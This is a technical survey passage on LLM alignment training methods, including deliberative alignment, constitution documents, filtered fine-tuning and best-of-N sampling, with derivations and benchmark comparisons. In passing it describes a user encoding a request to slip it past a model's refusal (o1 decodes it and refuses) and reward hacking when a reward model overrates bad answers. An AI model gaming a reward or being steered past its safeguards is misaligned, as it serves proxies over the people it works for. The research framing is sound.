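Deliberative alignment is a close successor to the supervised part of Self-Align. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes it as the safety training for the company's o-series reasoning models. The developers put the relevant part of OpenAI's safety policy in the prompt, have a model write its reasoning and an answer, and fine-tune on both with the policy removed from the prompt. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) calls this context distillation too.

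OpenAI's method differs mainly in keeping the reasoning in the training text, whereas Self-Align deletes the internal thoughts. OpenAI's model can therefore recall a policy and work out how it applies before it answers. In one example, a user encodes a request for payment methods that the police can't trace. The model, o1, decodes the message in its reasoning, recalls the policy on helping with wrongdoing, and refuses. A reward model that is given the policy also filters the training answers, so this stage is a form of filtered fine-tuning.

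*Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) points out a drawback of training on recited rules. The supervised loss weights the text of a rule as heavily as the analysis that follows, so part of the training goes to memorising rules rather than learning to apply them.

OpenAI follows the supervised stage with reinforcement learning, using the same reward model. It reports that o1 refused harmful requests more reliably than GPT-4o and refused fewer harmless ones. But o1 differs from GPT-4o in many other ways, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the written policy or each training stage contributed. OpenAI also used the method for an open model, GPT-OSS-20B, according to *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025).

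### Longer documents with reasons

Self-Align's rules are mostly a sentence long and give no reasons. In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its own list of principles with a document that explains why its Claude models should behave in certain ways, and kept firm rules only for some especially dangerous cases. Anthropic argues in *Claude's new constitution* that a model given reasons can handle situations that no rule anticipated. Willison (2026) puts the document at over 35,000 tokens, almost 20 times the length of the Self-Align prompt.

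Claude models use the constitution to write training data for later models. The data includes texts about the constitution, conversations in which it matters, answers that follow it, and rankings of possible answers. The first three can be used for supervised training, and the rankings are AI preference labels like those in Constitutional AI.

Some of this text evidently ends up in the model's weights. In late 2025, a user named Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a long description of its values that wasn't in its prompt, and Anthropic confirmed that it had used the document in training. Reciting principles doesn't prove that a model follows them, and Anthropic warns that Claude may not always do so.

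OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the new version groups its guidance under five values, including faithfulness to human intent and honesty, and drops much of the detailed advice on style.

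Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar in substance to the old one. He criticises many of the new examples for having obvious answers, which teach a model little about difficult cases. According to a Chinese news report, *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (凤凰网, 2026), OpenAI said that its current models don't fully follow the new text and that it is exploring new training methods. The Model Spec therefore partly describes what OpenAI hopes to achieve.

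### Separating the supervised part from reinforcement learning

Work by Li, Wichers and colleagues (May 2026) gives better evidence about what supervised training on principles contributes. They added a stage between pretraining and alignment fine-tuning in which the model reads synthetic documents that discuss its Model Spec. Two models fine-tuned on identical examples of good behaviour could still end up with different values, depending on which spec the earlier documents had discussed. A polite refusal, for example, could reflect several principles, and the documents affect which one the model generalises from. Self-Align can't produce this difference, because its training text contains the answers but never the principles behind them.

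Anthropic studied the combination of training methods it uses for Claude, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. It tested whether the models misbehaved in staged situations unlike those in their training. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, supervised fine-tuning on good answers to difficult questions, and reinforcement learning each reduced the rate of misbehaviour. It seemed to the researchers that teaching the principles can work better than only showing examples of good behaviour, and that doing both works best.

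According to the blogger ice-ice-bear (2026), the researchers also tested whether reinforcement learning erases what the supervised stages have taught. They gave several Haiku models different supervised training, then put each through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. The models that were better aligned at the start stayed ahead throughout on all three measures, including adherence to the constitution, so this reinforcement learning did not erase the effects of the supervised training. However, the test was mild because the reinforcement learning was itself meant to make the models safer. Training that rewards only success at a task might erase more of the earlier gains.

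## How far these methods differ from reinforcement learning

Researchers disagree about whether these methods are reinforcement learning. Lu and colleagues called Quark "an online, off-policy reinforcement learning (RL) algorithm". It is online because it collects new samples during training, and off-policy because it also learns from samples written by earlier versions of the model. Dong and colleagues presented RAFT in 2023 as an alternative to reinforcement learning algorithms. Two years later, Xiong and colleagues, including three of the RAFT researchers, described it as "arguably the most basic RL algorithm" for language models. Liu and colleagues wrote that Chain of Hindsight learns from all feedback "without resorting to reinforcement learning". Luo's team presented feedback-conditional policies as an alternative to optimising a reward, but Tayal and colleagues classed them as "verbal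 reinforcement learning" in their survey.

Part of the disagreement is over what "reinforcement learning" means. It can mean the problem of finding the behaviour with the highest expected reward, or the algorithms usually applied to that problem, such as PPO. Dong and colleagues state their goal as maximising expected reward, so RAFT tackles the reinforcement learning problem without using one of the usual algorithms.

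### Three meanings of "without reinforcement learning"

"Without reinforcement learning" can mean that a method uses no numerical reward, has no policy-gradient step, or doesn't sample from the policy while training it.

| Method | Uses a numerical reward | Uses a policy-gradient algorithm | Samples from the changing policy during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF with PPO | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Best-of-N | Yes | No | No, the policy isn't trained |
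| RAFT | Yes | No | Yes, in every round |
| Quark | Yes | No | Yes, in every round |
| Chain of Hindsight | No, only preference labels | No | No |
| Self-Align | No | No | No, the model writes the answers before each fine-tuning stage |

None of the five methods uses a policy-gradient algorithm, but only Chain of Hindsight and Self-Align avoid reinforcement learning in every sense, and even Chain of Hindsight's good-or-bad labels could be called a two-valued reward. The last column doesn't settle whether a method counts as reinforcement learning, because offline reinforcement learning also works from a fixed dataset. RAFT and Quark fit the description "without reinforcement learning" least well, and mathematically they are even closer to the methods they were meant to replace.

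### Fine-tuning on kept answers as a policy gradient

The expected reward for a prompt is the sum of π(y|x) r(x,y) over all answers y. To increase it, an algorithm needs its gradient, the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters raises it fastest. Since the gradient of π equals π times the gradient of log π,

$$\nabla \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

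The algorithm can therefore sample answers, compute ∇ log π for each and weight it by the reward. This is REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method. Supervised fine-tuning on an answer y also moves the parameters in the direction ∇ log π(y|x). If the reward is 1 for every kept answer and 0 for the rest, REINFORCE makes the same update as supervised fine-tuning on the kept answers.

In RAFT, whether the developer keeps an answer depends on the other samples. In the four-answer example, with N = 4 and ties broken at random, the developer keeps a sampled A 2% of the time, a B 18%, a C 52% and a D 86%. On average, RAFT's first update is a policy-gradient step with these probabilities as the rewards.

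Unlike PPO, RAFT gives no answer a negative weight, but for fresh samples this makes no difference on average. Probabilities always add up to 1, so the average of ∇ log π over the policy's own samples is zero, and subtracting the same number from every reward leaves the expected gradient unchanged. On average, one sample in four survives, and subtracting 0.25 from each answer's chance of surviving gives weights of −0.23 for A, −0.07 for B, +0.27 for C and +0.61 for D. Making C and D more likely has to make other answers less likely. The subtraction does reduce noise when the batch is small, which is one reason PPO estimates the expected reward.

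This equivalence holds only for the first update after sampling. RAFT then makes many more updates with the same answers as the policy changes. GRPO also reuses samples but replaces them more often. In the experiments in *Is it RL or Data?* (2026), repeated filtered fine-tuning refreshed the sampling policy three times and GRPO refreshed it 300 times. Xiong and colleagues also tested RAFT++, a variant that adds PPO's correction for old samples and its limit on update size. The main remaining difference between RAFT++ and a policy-gradient method is that RAFT++ does not train on the rejected answers.

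Supervised training on someone else's answers fits the same formula, with an extra factor. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, write it as a policy gradient in which an answer earns a reward of 1 if it matches the example exactly, multiplied by 1/π, where π is the probability that the policy writes that answer. If the policy would write the example one time in 100, the factor is 100, which makes up for its rarity. By this argument all supervised fine-tuning is reinforcement learning, including Chain of Hindsight and Self-Align, so the argument can't separate methods that are reinforcement learning from those that aren't. Wu and colleagues argue that the factor 1/π gives too much weight to improbable examples, which leads to unstable updates and overfitting.

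### A lower bound on expected reward

A second derivation covers the later updates too. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, apply an inequality from older work on reinforcement learning. For any positive number u,

$$u \ge 1 + \log u$$

and the two sides are equal only at u = 1. Suppose that the samples come from the reference model, that rewards are never negative, and that the new policy writes only answers that the reference model could write. The expected reward J of the new policy is then the average of R(y) π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over the reference model's answers. Setting u to the ratio of the two probabilities gives

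$$J(\pi) \ge \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[R(y)\left(1 + \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

If R is 1 for kept answers and 0 for others, training can change only one part of the right-hand side, the average log-probability of the kept answers. This average is the supervised objective, so filtered fine-tuning raises a lower bound on expected reward.

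At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model and the bound is exact, but it loosens as the policy moves away from the reference. When a kept answer becomes four times as likely, its true contribution to expected reward also becomes four times as large, but the bound counts it as only 2.4 times as large. If the policy instead stops writing an answer that was kept even once, it may lose little or no expected reward, but the logarithm sends the bound to minus infinity. Filtered fine-tuning therefore can't drop an answer that passed the filter by luck.

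Qin and Springenberg illustrate this with a choice between two levers. The left lever gives a reward of 1 half the time, and the right lever always does. A reference policy pulls each equally often, so twice as many of its successful pulls are of the right lever as of the left. A policy trained on those successes pulls the right lever two-thirds of the time and earns an average reward of 5/6. Always pulling the right lever would earn 1.

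The problem disappears if a given answer always gets the same reward and the filter keeps only answers with the highest reward. Perfect training on the kept answers then reaches the maximum reward, however loose the bound has become. RAFT with a reward model is closer to the lever example, since it keeps an A whenever all four samples are A.

Fresh samples help because they make the bound equal to the expected reward again. In the lever example, each new round of sampling, filtering and perfect training doubles the odds of choosing the right lever, from 1:1 to 2:1, then 4:1, then 8:1. The average reward rises from 0.75 to 0.83, then 0.90, then 0.94. If the rule for rewarding answers is fixed and training is perfect, a round can never lower the expected reward, because the bound starts equal to it and training can only raise the bound.

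*Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) treats RAFT-type methods as expectation–maximisation, a statistical procedure that alternates between estimating hidden quantities and fitting a model to the estimates. It also criticises the usual practice of drawing the same number of samples for every prompt. If the developer does this and keeps all correct answers, easy prompts supply most of the training data. In one dataset in *Is it RL or Data?*, only 595 of the 7,961 kept samples came from hard prompts.

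### Tightening the bound with importance weights

Developers can also tighten the bound without new samples. Qin and Springenberg introduce a second distribution, q, and apply the inequality to π/q instead of π/π_ref:

$$J(\pi) \ge \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{q(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\, R(y)\left(1 + \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

This bound is exact when q equals the current policy. In practice, q is a slightly older copy of the policy. Each kept answer gets the importance weight q/π_ref in the supervised loss, so answers that the policy has come to favour count for more.

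In the lever example, if the policy pulls right two-thirds of the time, right pulls get a weight of 4/3 and left pulls get a weight of 2/3. Training on the weighted successes gives 4:1 odds of pulling right, the same as a second round with fresh samples. Weighting makes it possible to reuse old data instead of collecting new data, but it can't add an answer that the old data lacks.

The weights can also become extreme, because each answer's weight is a product over its tokens. If q gives each of 200 tokens a probability 5% higher than the reference model does, the weight is about 17,000, and a single answer can dominate the update. Qin and Springenberg limit the weights for this reason.

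The researchers tested the method on 1,000 curated reasoning examples with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. It scored 66.7% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition and 64.1% on a set of hard science questions, compared with published results of 56.7% and 60.6% for ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. The AIME gain is three problems out of 30. Google's Gemini model had written the examples, but its probabilities weren't available, so the researchers used the starting Qwen model as π_ref. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the weighting works in practice than that the theory is correct.

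Wu and colleagues propose an even simpler remedy, dynamic fine-tuning, which multiplies each token's loss by the token's current probability to cancel the factor 1/π. On five mathematics tests, ordinary fine-tuning raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 15.9% to 18.0%, and dynamic fine-tuning raised it to 31.6%.

*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2025) shows that this amounts to a particular choice of q, with a tighter bound than ordinary fine-tuning. But answers that are already probable under the policy get more weight, which makes them more probable still, and nothing stops the policy from drifting. After training on 10,000 medical questions, LLaMA-2-7B averaged 29.2% on three medical tests, down from 31.4% before training. Adding a KL penalty raised the average to 42.0%, compared with 33.4% for ordinary fine-tuning.

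### What negative weights add, and why they are unstable

Once the samples are old, ignoring the rejected answers does make a difference. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, examine what happens when a developer gives good answers a reward of +1 and bad ones −1, then trains repeatedly on the same samples. If μ is the policy that wrote them, the training objective is

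$$\sum_{y\ \text{good}} \mu(y) \log \pi(y) \;-\; \sum_{y\ \text{bad}} \mu(y) \log \pi(y)$$

The policy maximizes the first sum by imitating the good answers, but the second sum can grow without limit. Each time a bad answer becomes ten times less likely, the objective gains another 2.3 times μ(y), even if the policy has practically stopped writing that answer. Training therefore keeps lowering the probability of bad answers, which eventually damages the model's ability to write anything sensible. Drawing fresh samples from the current policy prevents this, because answers that the policy no longer writes no longer appear in the data.

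Filtered fine-tuning avoids the danger by dropping the second sum. Adding 1 to every reward has the same effect, because it turns +1 and −1 into 2 and 0. But the policy then learns only to imitate the good part of its old output, so it stays closer to the old policy and needs new samples sooner. Filtering also wastes the computation used to generate bad answers, and the waste is greatest on hard problems, where good answers are scarce.

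Le Roux and colleagues' method, TOPR, keeps the bad answers but reduces their influence as they become rare. Good answers have full weight, as in supervised fine-tuning. A bad answer has the weight

$$\min\left(1, \frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\right)$$

If a bad answer's probability was 0.1 when the policy wrote it and is now 0.01, its weight is 0.1, and the push against it weakens as it becomes less likely. Good answers aren't down-weighted this way, so the policy can recover one that it has accidentally made improbable.

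The researchers tested TOPR with Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, drawing 16 solutions to each training problem. Training with plain +1 and −1 rewards helped at first but then collapsed, and by the end most of the model's solutions lacked a readable final answer. Training on correct solutions alone was stable but clearly less accurate than TOPR, mainly because of problems the model seldom or never solved. TOPR worked best when correct solutions had 10% to 20% of the total weight, and accuracy dropped markedly when they had more than half. When the researchers trained for several rounds, keeping one correct solution per problem and filling the rest of the dataset with wrong ones, accuracy reached 79.6%, compared with 75.4% for samples chosen at random.

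A program could check the answers in these tests. With a reward model, training would push down some good answers. Negative examples don't always help in mathematics either. Xiong and colleagues found that training on prompts with only wrong answers can do serious harm, but that training on correct answers alone quickly made the policy less varied. The *OneReason Technical Report* (2026) found that giving negative samples less weight made reinforcement learning more stable.

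Quark and Chain of Hindsight learn from bad answers without giving them negative weights, so their objectives have a maximum and do not drive any answer's probability to zero. Le Roux and colleagues' analysis is also consistent with the Chain of Hindsight experiments, in which an unlikelihood baseline that directly lowered the probability of rejected answers performed poorly.

### Conditioning as Bayes' rule

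Quark's reward tokens, conditional fine-tuning and feedback-conditional policies all rely on Bayes' rule. If a model is trained perfectly on its own rated answers and then asked for a good one, its probability of giving each answer is the old probability times that answer's chance of being rated good, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Filtering gives the same result if the developer keeps each answer with a probability equal to its chance of a good rating. Conditioning therefore has the same weakness as filtering in the two-lever example. A model asked for a reward of 1 pulls the left lever a third of the time, because a third of the successes in its training data came from that lever, and it copies lucky successes too.

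Luo and colleagues showed that the conditioned policy is also the best policy for the RLHF objective with β = 1 if the reward is the logarithm of the chance of a good rating. Each new round of sampling and training multiplies each response's probability by that chance again, so after t rounds the policy is the best one for β = 1/t. Adding rounds therefore has the same effect as weakening the KL penalty. In the earlier example with the comment "clear and complete", a second round raises the mean reward from 2.27 to 2.58.

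The conditioned policy only reweights the reference model's answers, so any answer with zero probability under the reference model keeps zero probability. An answer too rare to appear in the training samples is effectively ruled out too. Chain of Hindsight has the same limit, with a fixed dataset in place of π_ref. A model can get past this limit by drawing new samples after training, as Quark does, or by generalising. Luo and colleagues hope for generalisation, which they compare to an image generator drawing a banana surfing on the ocean without having seen one. Bayes' rule doesn't guarantee this, so experiments are needed to find out whether it happens.

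Even when conditional training and RLHF have the same ideal policy, they can produce different policies if the model can't match that ideal exactly. Conditional training, like fine-tuning on best-of-N samples, minimises the forward KL divergence from the ideal policy, while RLHF minimises the backward KL divergence.

### Best-of-N and the best policy for the RLHF objective

As explained earlier, the best policy for the RLHF objective, π*, multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and divides by the total, Z. Researchers call it an exponentially tilted version of the reference model. Rewriting the objective in terms of π* shows why it is the best:

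$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the policy, and the second is largest when π equals π*. In the four-answer example with β = 1, Z is 4.70 and the highest possible value is log 4.70, or 1.55.

| Answer | Reference model | Tilted policy, β = 1 | Best-of-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
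| A | 0.4 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| Mean reward | 1.0 | 2.08 | 2.08 |
| KL divergence, in nats | 0 | 0.54 | 0.59 |

Best-of-4 needs slightly more divergence because it almost eliminates A and can't make D more than four times as likely as before. It also depends only on the order of the rewards, not their size. If D's reward were 10 instead of 3, the tilted policy would return D 99.9% of the time, while best-of-4 would still return it 34% of the time.

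Best-of-N sampling reaches the optimum of a reinforcement learning problem without any learning, though the reward in that problem depends on an answer's rank instead of its score. Without ties, best-of-N multiplies each answer's probability by N times F(y) to the power N − 1, where F(y) is the answer's rank from 0 to 1. The result is exactly the tilted policy for the reward log F(y), with β = 1/(N − 1). *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025) proves more generally that filters of this kind solve the RLHF objective with a reshaped reward.

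With the original reward, the gap between best-of-N and the tilted policy can be small or large. According to *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026), best-of-N approaches the tilted policy as N grows if rewards are bounded and some further conditions hold. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives an example with three possible answers in which best-of-N stays clearly short of the best trade-off until N is about 50.

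That paper proposes soft best-of-N, which approaches the tilted policy directly. The system draws N answers as usual, then picks one at random with probability proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. If the draws are A, A, B and C, and β = 1, the weights are 1, 1, 2.7 and 7.4. The system then returns C 61% of the time, B 22% and A 17%, whereas best-of-4 would always return C. As β approaches zero, the method becomes ordinary best-of-N, and when β is very large, it amounts to a single draw.

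For a fixed β, the distance from the tilted policy shrinks in proportion to 1/N. In the four-answer example, the paper's bound is 0.31 nats for N = 4 and 0.02 for N = 64. A small β requires far more samples. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, it takes about 55,000 samples for the bound to guarantee a distance below 0.1 nats, although this is a worst case.

Rejection sampling in its original statistical sense samples exactly from the tilted policy. The system draws one answer at a time and accepts it with probability $e^{(r - r_{\max})/\beta}$, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward. In the example, it accepts every D, 37% of Cs, 14% of Bs and 5% of As, and needs 4.3 draws on average, slightly more than best-of-4. But a developer may not know the highest possible reward, and if answers close to it are rare, the system rejects almost everything. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking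 in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests best-of-Poisson, which picks the best of a random number of answers and comes within about 0.001 nats of the tilted policy in the paper's analysis.

*Multiple Importance Sampling for Guided Speculative Inference* (2026) notes that the KL-regularised approach may be less prone to reward hacking than ordinary best-of-N. The five-answer example, in which the reward model overrates answer E, partly supports this. With β = 1, soft best-of-N returns E at most about 24% of the time however many samples it draws, while ordinary best-of-N returns it almost always for very large N. At N = 4, however, ordinary best-of-N returns E only 4% of the time. Tilting weights answers by the size of their rewards, so it is more vulnerable when the reward model gives a bad answer a very high score.

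## Results when the methods are tested side by side

Most of the results so far come from researchers who compared their own method with baselines they built themselves. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) instead applied several existing methods to one model, with the same prompts and preference data. They mainly wanted to find out whether AI judges could stand in for people in this kind of research, so they had less reason to favour any one method.

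### AlpacaFarm

Dubois and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on 10,000 instructions with example answers. The resulting model wrote two answers to each of another 10,000 instructions, and judges picked the better one. Methods that sample during training could also use 20,000 unlabeled instructions.

The researchers ran the experiment twice. In one version, 16 crowdworkers labelled the pairs, at a cost of about $3,000. In the other, the labels came from 13 simulated judges, each an OpenAI model with its own prompt. The researchers reversed a quarter of the simulated labels at random to imitate the inconsistency of human judges. Each finished system then answered 805 test instructions, and judges compared its answers with those of Davinci003, an older OpenAI model.

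| Method | Win rate with simulated labels and judges | Win rate with human labels and judges |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| DPO | 46.8% | not tested |
| Best-of-1,024 | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration, one round | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| Starting model | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Fine-tuning on preferred answers | 36.6% | 37.9% |
| Quark | 35.6% | not tested |
| Binary reward conditioning | 32.4% | not tested |

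Expert iteration here means fine-tuning once on the best of N answers, like a single round of RAFT. Binary reward conditioning is conditional fine-tuning with a "good" or "bad" token before each answer.

With standard errors of about 1.7 points, PPO and best-of-N are practically tied in the simulation, and PPO's 4.4-point lead among human judges is suggestive but not conclusive. Both clearly beat the starting model. Expert iteration improved on it in the simulation, but its 1.4-point gain among human judges could easily be chance.

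The 51% human win rate for best-of-N probably comes from 16 samples per answer. The results table gives N as 1,024, but elsewhere Dubois and colleagues report the same 51% for best-of-16 and put the best N at around 16. Even with 16 samples, best-of-N used 16 times as much computation per answer as PPO. *RewardBench 2* (2025) argues that best-of-N is better seen as a way to use more computation when generating answers than as an alternative to training methods, although comparing the two can still be valid.

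Answer length is a bigger problem for the ranking. The starting model's answers averaged 278 characters. With human labels, the average rose to 458 for expert iteration, 565 for best-of-16, and between 620 and 680 for PPO at its best. These three methods rank in the same order by length as by win rate, and the human judges chose the longer of two answers 62% of the time. Dubois and colleagues say it isn't clear whether the longer answers were more accurate. Asked who made Berlin, the starting model said only that the German people did, while the PPO model wrote a full paragraph of history that wrongly described Otto von Bismarck as the city's mayor.

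The labels mattered about as much as the algorithm. When people judged PPO models trained on different labels, the win rate was 55% with human labels, 50% with labels from a single consistent GPT-4 prompt, and 43% with the deliberately noisy simulated labels, slightly below the starting model's 44%. Label noise also affected how the methods ranked. With the consistent GPT-4 labels, best-of-1,024 did much better than PPO and showed no overoptimisation, unlike in the experiment with human labels.

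Quark's poor result is weak evidence about the method Lu and colleagues designed, because Dubois and colleagues tested a modified version. They trained only on the top bin and discarded old samples in each round to save computation. This made it a form of filtered fine-tuning, and it still ranked answers to different prompts together, which may have favoured easy prompts over good answers. In preliminary tests it did better than training on all bins, but the full comparison doesn't include the original version. The reward of the modified version's samples rose during training, but its win rate didn't improve.

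Human raters didn't judge either conditioning method, because both had done badly in development. This was a reasonable way to save money, and the simulated ranking closely matched the human one for the methods tested both ways, but none of those methods used conditioning.

### Why conditioning looked better in the Chain of Hindsight experiments

Liu and colleagues used conditional fine-tuning as a baseline for Chain of Hindsight and found that it performed nearly as well as RLHF. On summaries, Chain of Hindsight had the highest ROUGE scores, followed by RLHF, with conditional fine-tuning close behind.

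Conditional fine-tuning and RLHF appeared to perform similarly in Chain of Hindsight's human evaluations, although the judges never compared the two directly. On summaries, Chain of Hindsight led conditional fine-tuning by 12.7 percentage points and RLHF by 14.5. On dialogue, it led them by 14.7 and 13.5 points, respectively. In AlpacaFarm, by contrast, PPO scored 14 points higher than binary reward conditioning.

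The source of the training answers probably explains much of the difference. In AlpacaFarm, the model had written both answers in each pair, so the preferred one was only the better of two of its usual answers. The reversed labels reduced the benefit further. In the four-answer example, perfect training on correctly labelled pairs raises the mean reward from 1.0 to 1.54, but only to 1.27 if a quarter of the labels are reversed. Liu and colleagues trained GPT-J on answers from other models, so it could improve by imitating them. The same pattern appears with plain fine-tuning on the preferred answers, which helped GPT-J considerably but gave AlpacaFarm's model no benefit.

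GPT-J also had more to learn, because it had not been trained to follow instructions. AlpacaFarm's model had already been through supervised fine-tuning, which raised its simulated win rate from 11% to 37%. Training GPT-J on any sensible answers would have taught it some of what AlpacaFarm's model had already learned.

The quality of the PPO baseline may matter too. Dubois and colleagues found that PPO worked much better when the value model started from the reward model's weights instead of the supervised model's. They planned 390 training steps, but performance peaked after 40 to 80. A team that missed either point would have ended up with a much weaker PPO model. Liu and colleagues say they tuned PPO and its reward model for the best possible results, so a weak baseline may not explain their findings.

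Finally, AlpacaFarm evaluated methods only by judges' preferences, while Liu and colleagues relied partly on ROUGE scores, which favour methods that imitate text.

The two sets of results are therefore compatible. Conditioning on a fixed set of labels can teach a model to imitate good answers from other sources, but it seems to add little when the model wrote all the answers itself. AlpacaFarm didn't test Chain of Hindsight's paired texts, which beat conditional fine-tuning in the original experiments. Luo and colleagues matched GRPO by using written feedback, but they needed fresh samples.

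### Filtered fine-tuning and PPO on preference data

In AlpacaFarm, expert iteration trained a model on best-of-N outputs, but the model scored three to five points below best-of-N itself. Khaki and colleagues found a similar weakness in 2024. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on conversations, sampled 16 answers to each of 10,300 prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness data and 12,193 from WebGPT, and trained on the answers in several ways. GPT-4 judged the resulting models on MT-Bench, which is scored out of 10, and against Davinci003 on 300 AlpacaEval questions.

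| Training | Anthropic data: MT-Bench | Anthropic data: AlpacaEval | WebGPT data: MT-Bench | WebGPT data: AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.12 | 60.2% | 5.12 | 60.2% |
| Fine-tuning on the best of 16 | 4.84 | 60.2% | 5.23 | 71.0% |
| PPO | 5.22 | 69.2% | 5.11 | 69.8% |
| DPO on the original pairs | 5.26 | 65.3% | 5.14 | 65.6% |
| RS-DPO, threshold 0.85 | 5.49 | 74.2% | 5.35 | 74.9% |

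The paper reporting these results also introduces RS-DPO, which applies DPO to pairs of samples with clearly different rewards. The AlpacaEval figures have standard errors of 2.5 to 2.8 points.

On Anthropic's data, filtered fine-tuning left the AlpacaEval win rate unchanged and lowered the MT-Bench score, while PPO improved both. On WebGPT's data, filtered fine-tuning did at least as well as PPO. In a repeat of the WebGPT test with a reward model trained on less data, filtered fine-tuning again scored slightly higher than PPO, 68.2% to 65.2%.

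Part of Khaki and colleagues' explanation is that filtered fine-tuning wastes the other 15 answers, and one of their experiments partly tests this. They ran DPO on the best and worst of the same 16 samples, so the only new information came from the worst answer. This raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 60.2% to 72.5% on Anthropic's data, as their explanation predicts, but only from 68.2% to 69.2% on WebGPT's data, with the smaller reward-model dataset. DPO also uses a different loss, which may account for some of the gain.

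PPO again ran under tight memory limits. Even with eight 40-gigabyte processors, the researchers had to store the policy and reward model at reduced precision and train only a small set of added weights. They also trained for just 150 to 200 steps. A better-equipped team might have got better results from PPO.

A better reward model improved both filtered fine-tuning and PPO. On WebGPT's data, the reward model trained on more preferences raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 68.2% to 71.0% for filtered fine-tuning and from 65.2% to 69.8% for PPO. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports a larger effect for rejection sampling with 16 samples on IMDB, a dataset of film reviews. The method won 28.4% of comparisons with human responses when it used an ordinary reward model, and 38.2% when it used one trained adversarially to be more cautious. With 128 samples, the win rates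 were 34.2% and 36.8%. Switching to the more cautious reward model at 16 samples therefore helped more than taking eight times as many samples with the ordinary one.

*Progressively Label Enhancement for Large Language Model Alignment* (Liu, Xu and Geng, 2024) compared RAFT with PPO and DPO on the full set of Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues. It used Llama 3 8B and trained only a small set of added weights for each method. This removes one objection to the original RAFT experiment, which restricted only PPO in this way.

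| Training | Average reward | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −1.34 | 8.42 |
| DPO | −0.96 | 15.59 |
| PPO | −0.87 | 16.35 |
| RAFT, N = 4 | −0.82 | 8.52 |
| Progressive label enhancement | −0.75 | 8.45 |

RAFT achieved slightly higher reward than PPO and kept perplexity almost as low as supervised fine-tuning did. The researchers used default settings for the older methods and said that other settings made no significant difference, although PPO's results in AlpacaFarm depended heavily on its settings. A model produced the reward scores, and the human judges compared only the new method with each baseline, on 50 prompts. This test supports the claim that RAFT changes a model's language less than PPO does, but it is weak evidence that people would prefer RAFT's answers.

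The new method in the last row combines ideas from Self-Align and RAFT. The model answers each prompt once normally and once with three written principles in its input, and a reward model scores both answers. If the principles improved the score enough, training favours the better answer over the worse one. Otherwise, training uses both answers, weighted by their scores. The result suggests that principles can help generate good training answers, but it can't show how well Self-Align would do by itself, because this method also uses a reward model and a ranking loss.

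### RAFT and GRPO on mathematics

More recent comparisons with reinforcement learning mostly use problems with checkable answers, so they test how well each method learns from a reliable reward. They can't show which method works better when the reward model doesn't accurately predict what people want.

Xiong and colleagues trained two models on a pool of about 860,000 mathematics problems. In each round, the current model wrote four answers to each of 1,024 problems, and a program checked the final results. RAFT trained only on the correct answers, while GRPO trained on both correct and incorrect ones. They tuned every algorithm and averaged accuracy over three mathematics tests, with 16 answers per question.

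| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LLaMA-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| Iterative DPO | 48.8% | not tested |
| REINFORCE | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |

RAFT was about level with PPO and two to four points behind GRPO. RAFT++, which adds PPO's correction for old samples and its limit on updates, closed most of the gap with GRPO. With a limit of 20%, a token that had a probability of 0.50 when the model wrote it stops contributing to the update once its probability exceeds 0.60. The limit was needed because the correction alone did worse than ordinary RAFT.

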